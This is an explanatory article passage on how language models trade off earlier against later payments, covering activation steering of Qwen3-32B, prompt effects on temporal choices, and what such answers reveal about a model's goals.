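In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) changed the choices of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, by altering its internal activity. They recorded the model's activity on pairs of answers such as "What we can deliver in the next 30 days" and "What position we want in 10 years", and subtracted the average for the short-term answers from the average for the long-term ones. They then added this difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model answered questions about money that had not been used to compute the difference.

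Without any intervention, the model chose to wait only if the later payment was at least about 2.7 times the earlier one, averaged over delays from an hour to ten years. A strong push towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.3, and an equally strong push towards the long term lowered it to 1.1. At a delay of ten years, the ratio was more than 56 times as high under the short-term push as under the long-term one. Random changes of the same size had smaller effects with no consistent direction.

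The experiment shows that something inside the model affects both kinds of choice, but it does not show that this is a discount factor. Mráz and Shenk point out that long-term answers tend to be more abstract and less urgent than short-term ones, so the intervention may have changed those qualities too. The strongest interventions were also very large compared with the model's normal activity.

Changing the prompt can have a similar effect without access to the model's internals. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models chose later payments when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. The models only partly adapted their choices to the identity or location of the person they were supposed to help.

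### What choices about money reveal about a model's goals

Halevy's students could receive $100, but a language model receives nothing, so its answer may be a prediction of what a typical person would choose, advice for the user, or a preference that would also guide its actions. The wording of the question can favour one of these interpretations. Mráz and Shenk wrote as a user asking what to do with an offer, while Mazeika and colleagues asked which of two states of the world the model would prefer. Even when asked for its own preference, a model that only imitated human answers could produce a hyperbolic curve.

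The answers don't reveal the discount factor used in training either. A model trained with γ = 1 could still answer questions about money in a way that fits hyperbolic discounting, for instance because it learned that pattern from human writing.

Whether or not a language model has goals of its own, its answers about money matter when it gives advice. A user who follows its advice to take $31 today over $620 next week gives up $589.

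Some evidence suggests that models' stated preferences carry over to their other answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option they had rated highest more than 60% of the time. But this was a test of what models say, and it did not involve delays. Researchers could test a model's discounting more directly by giving it a long task in which extra work early on saves more work later, varying how much later the saving comes, and letting the model revise its plan partway through. As in Halevy's experiment, they could then check whether the model keeps to its earlier choice, and the choice would affect how well it did the task.
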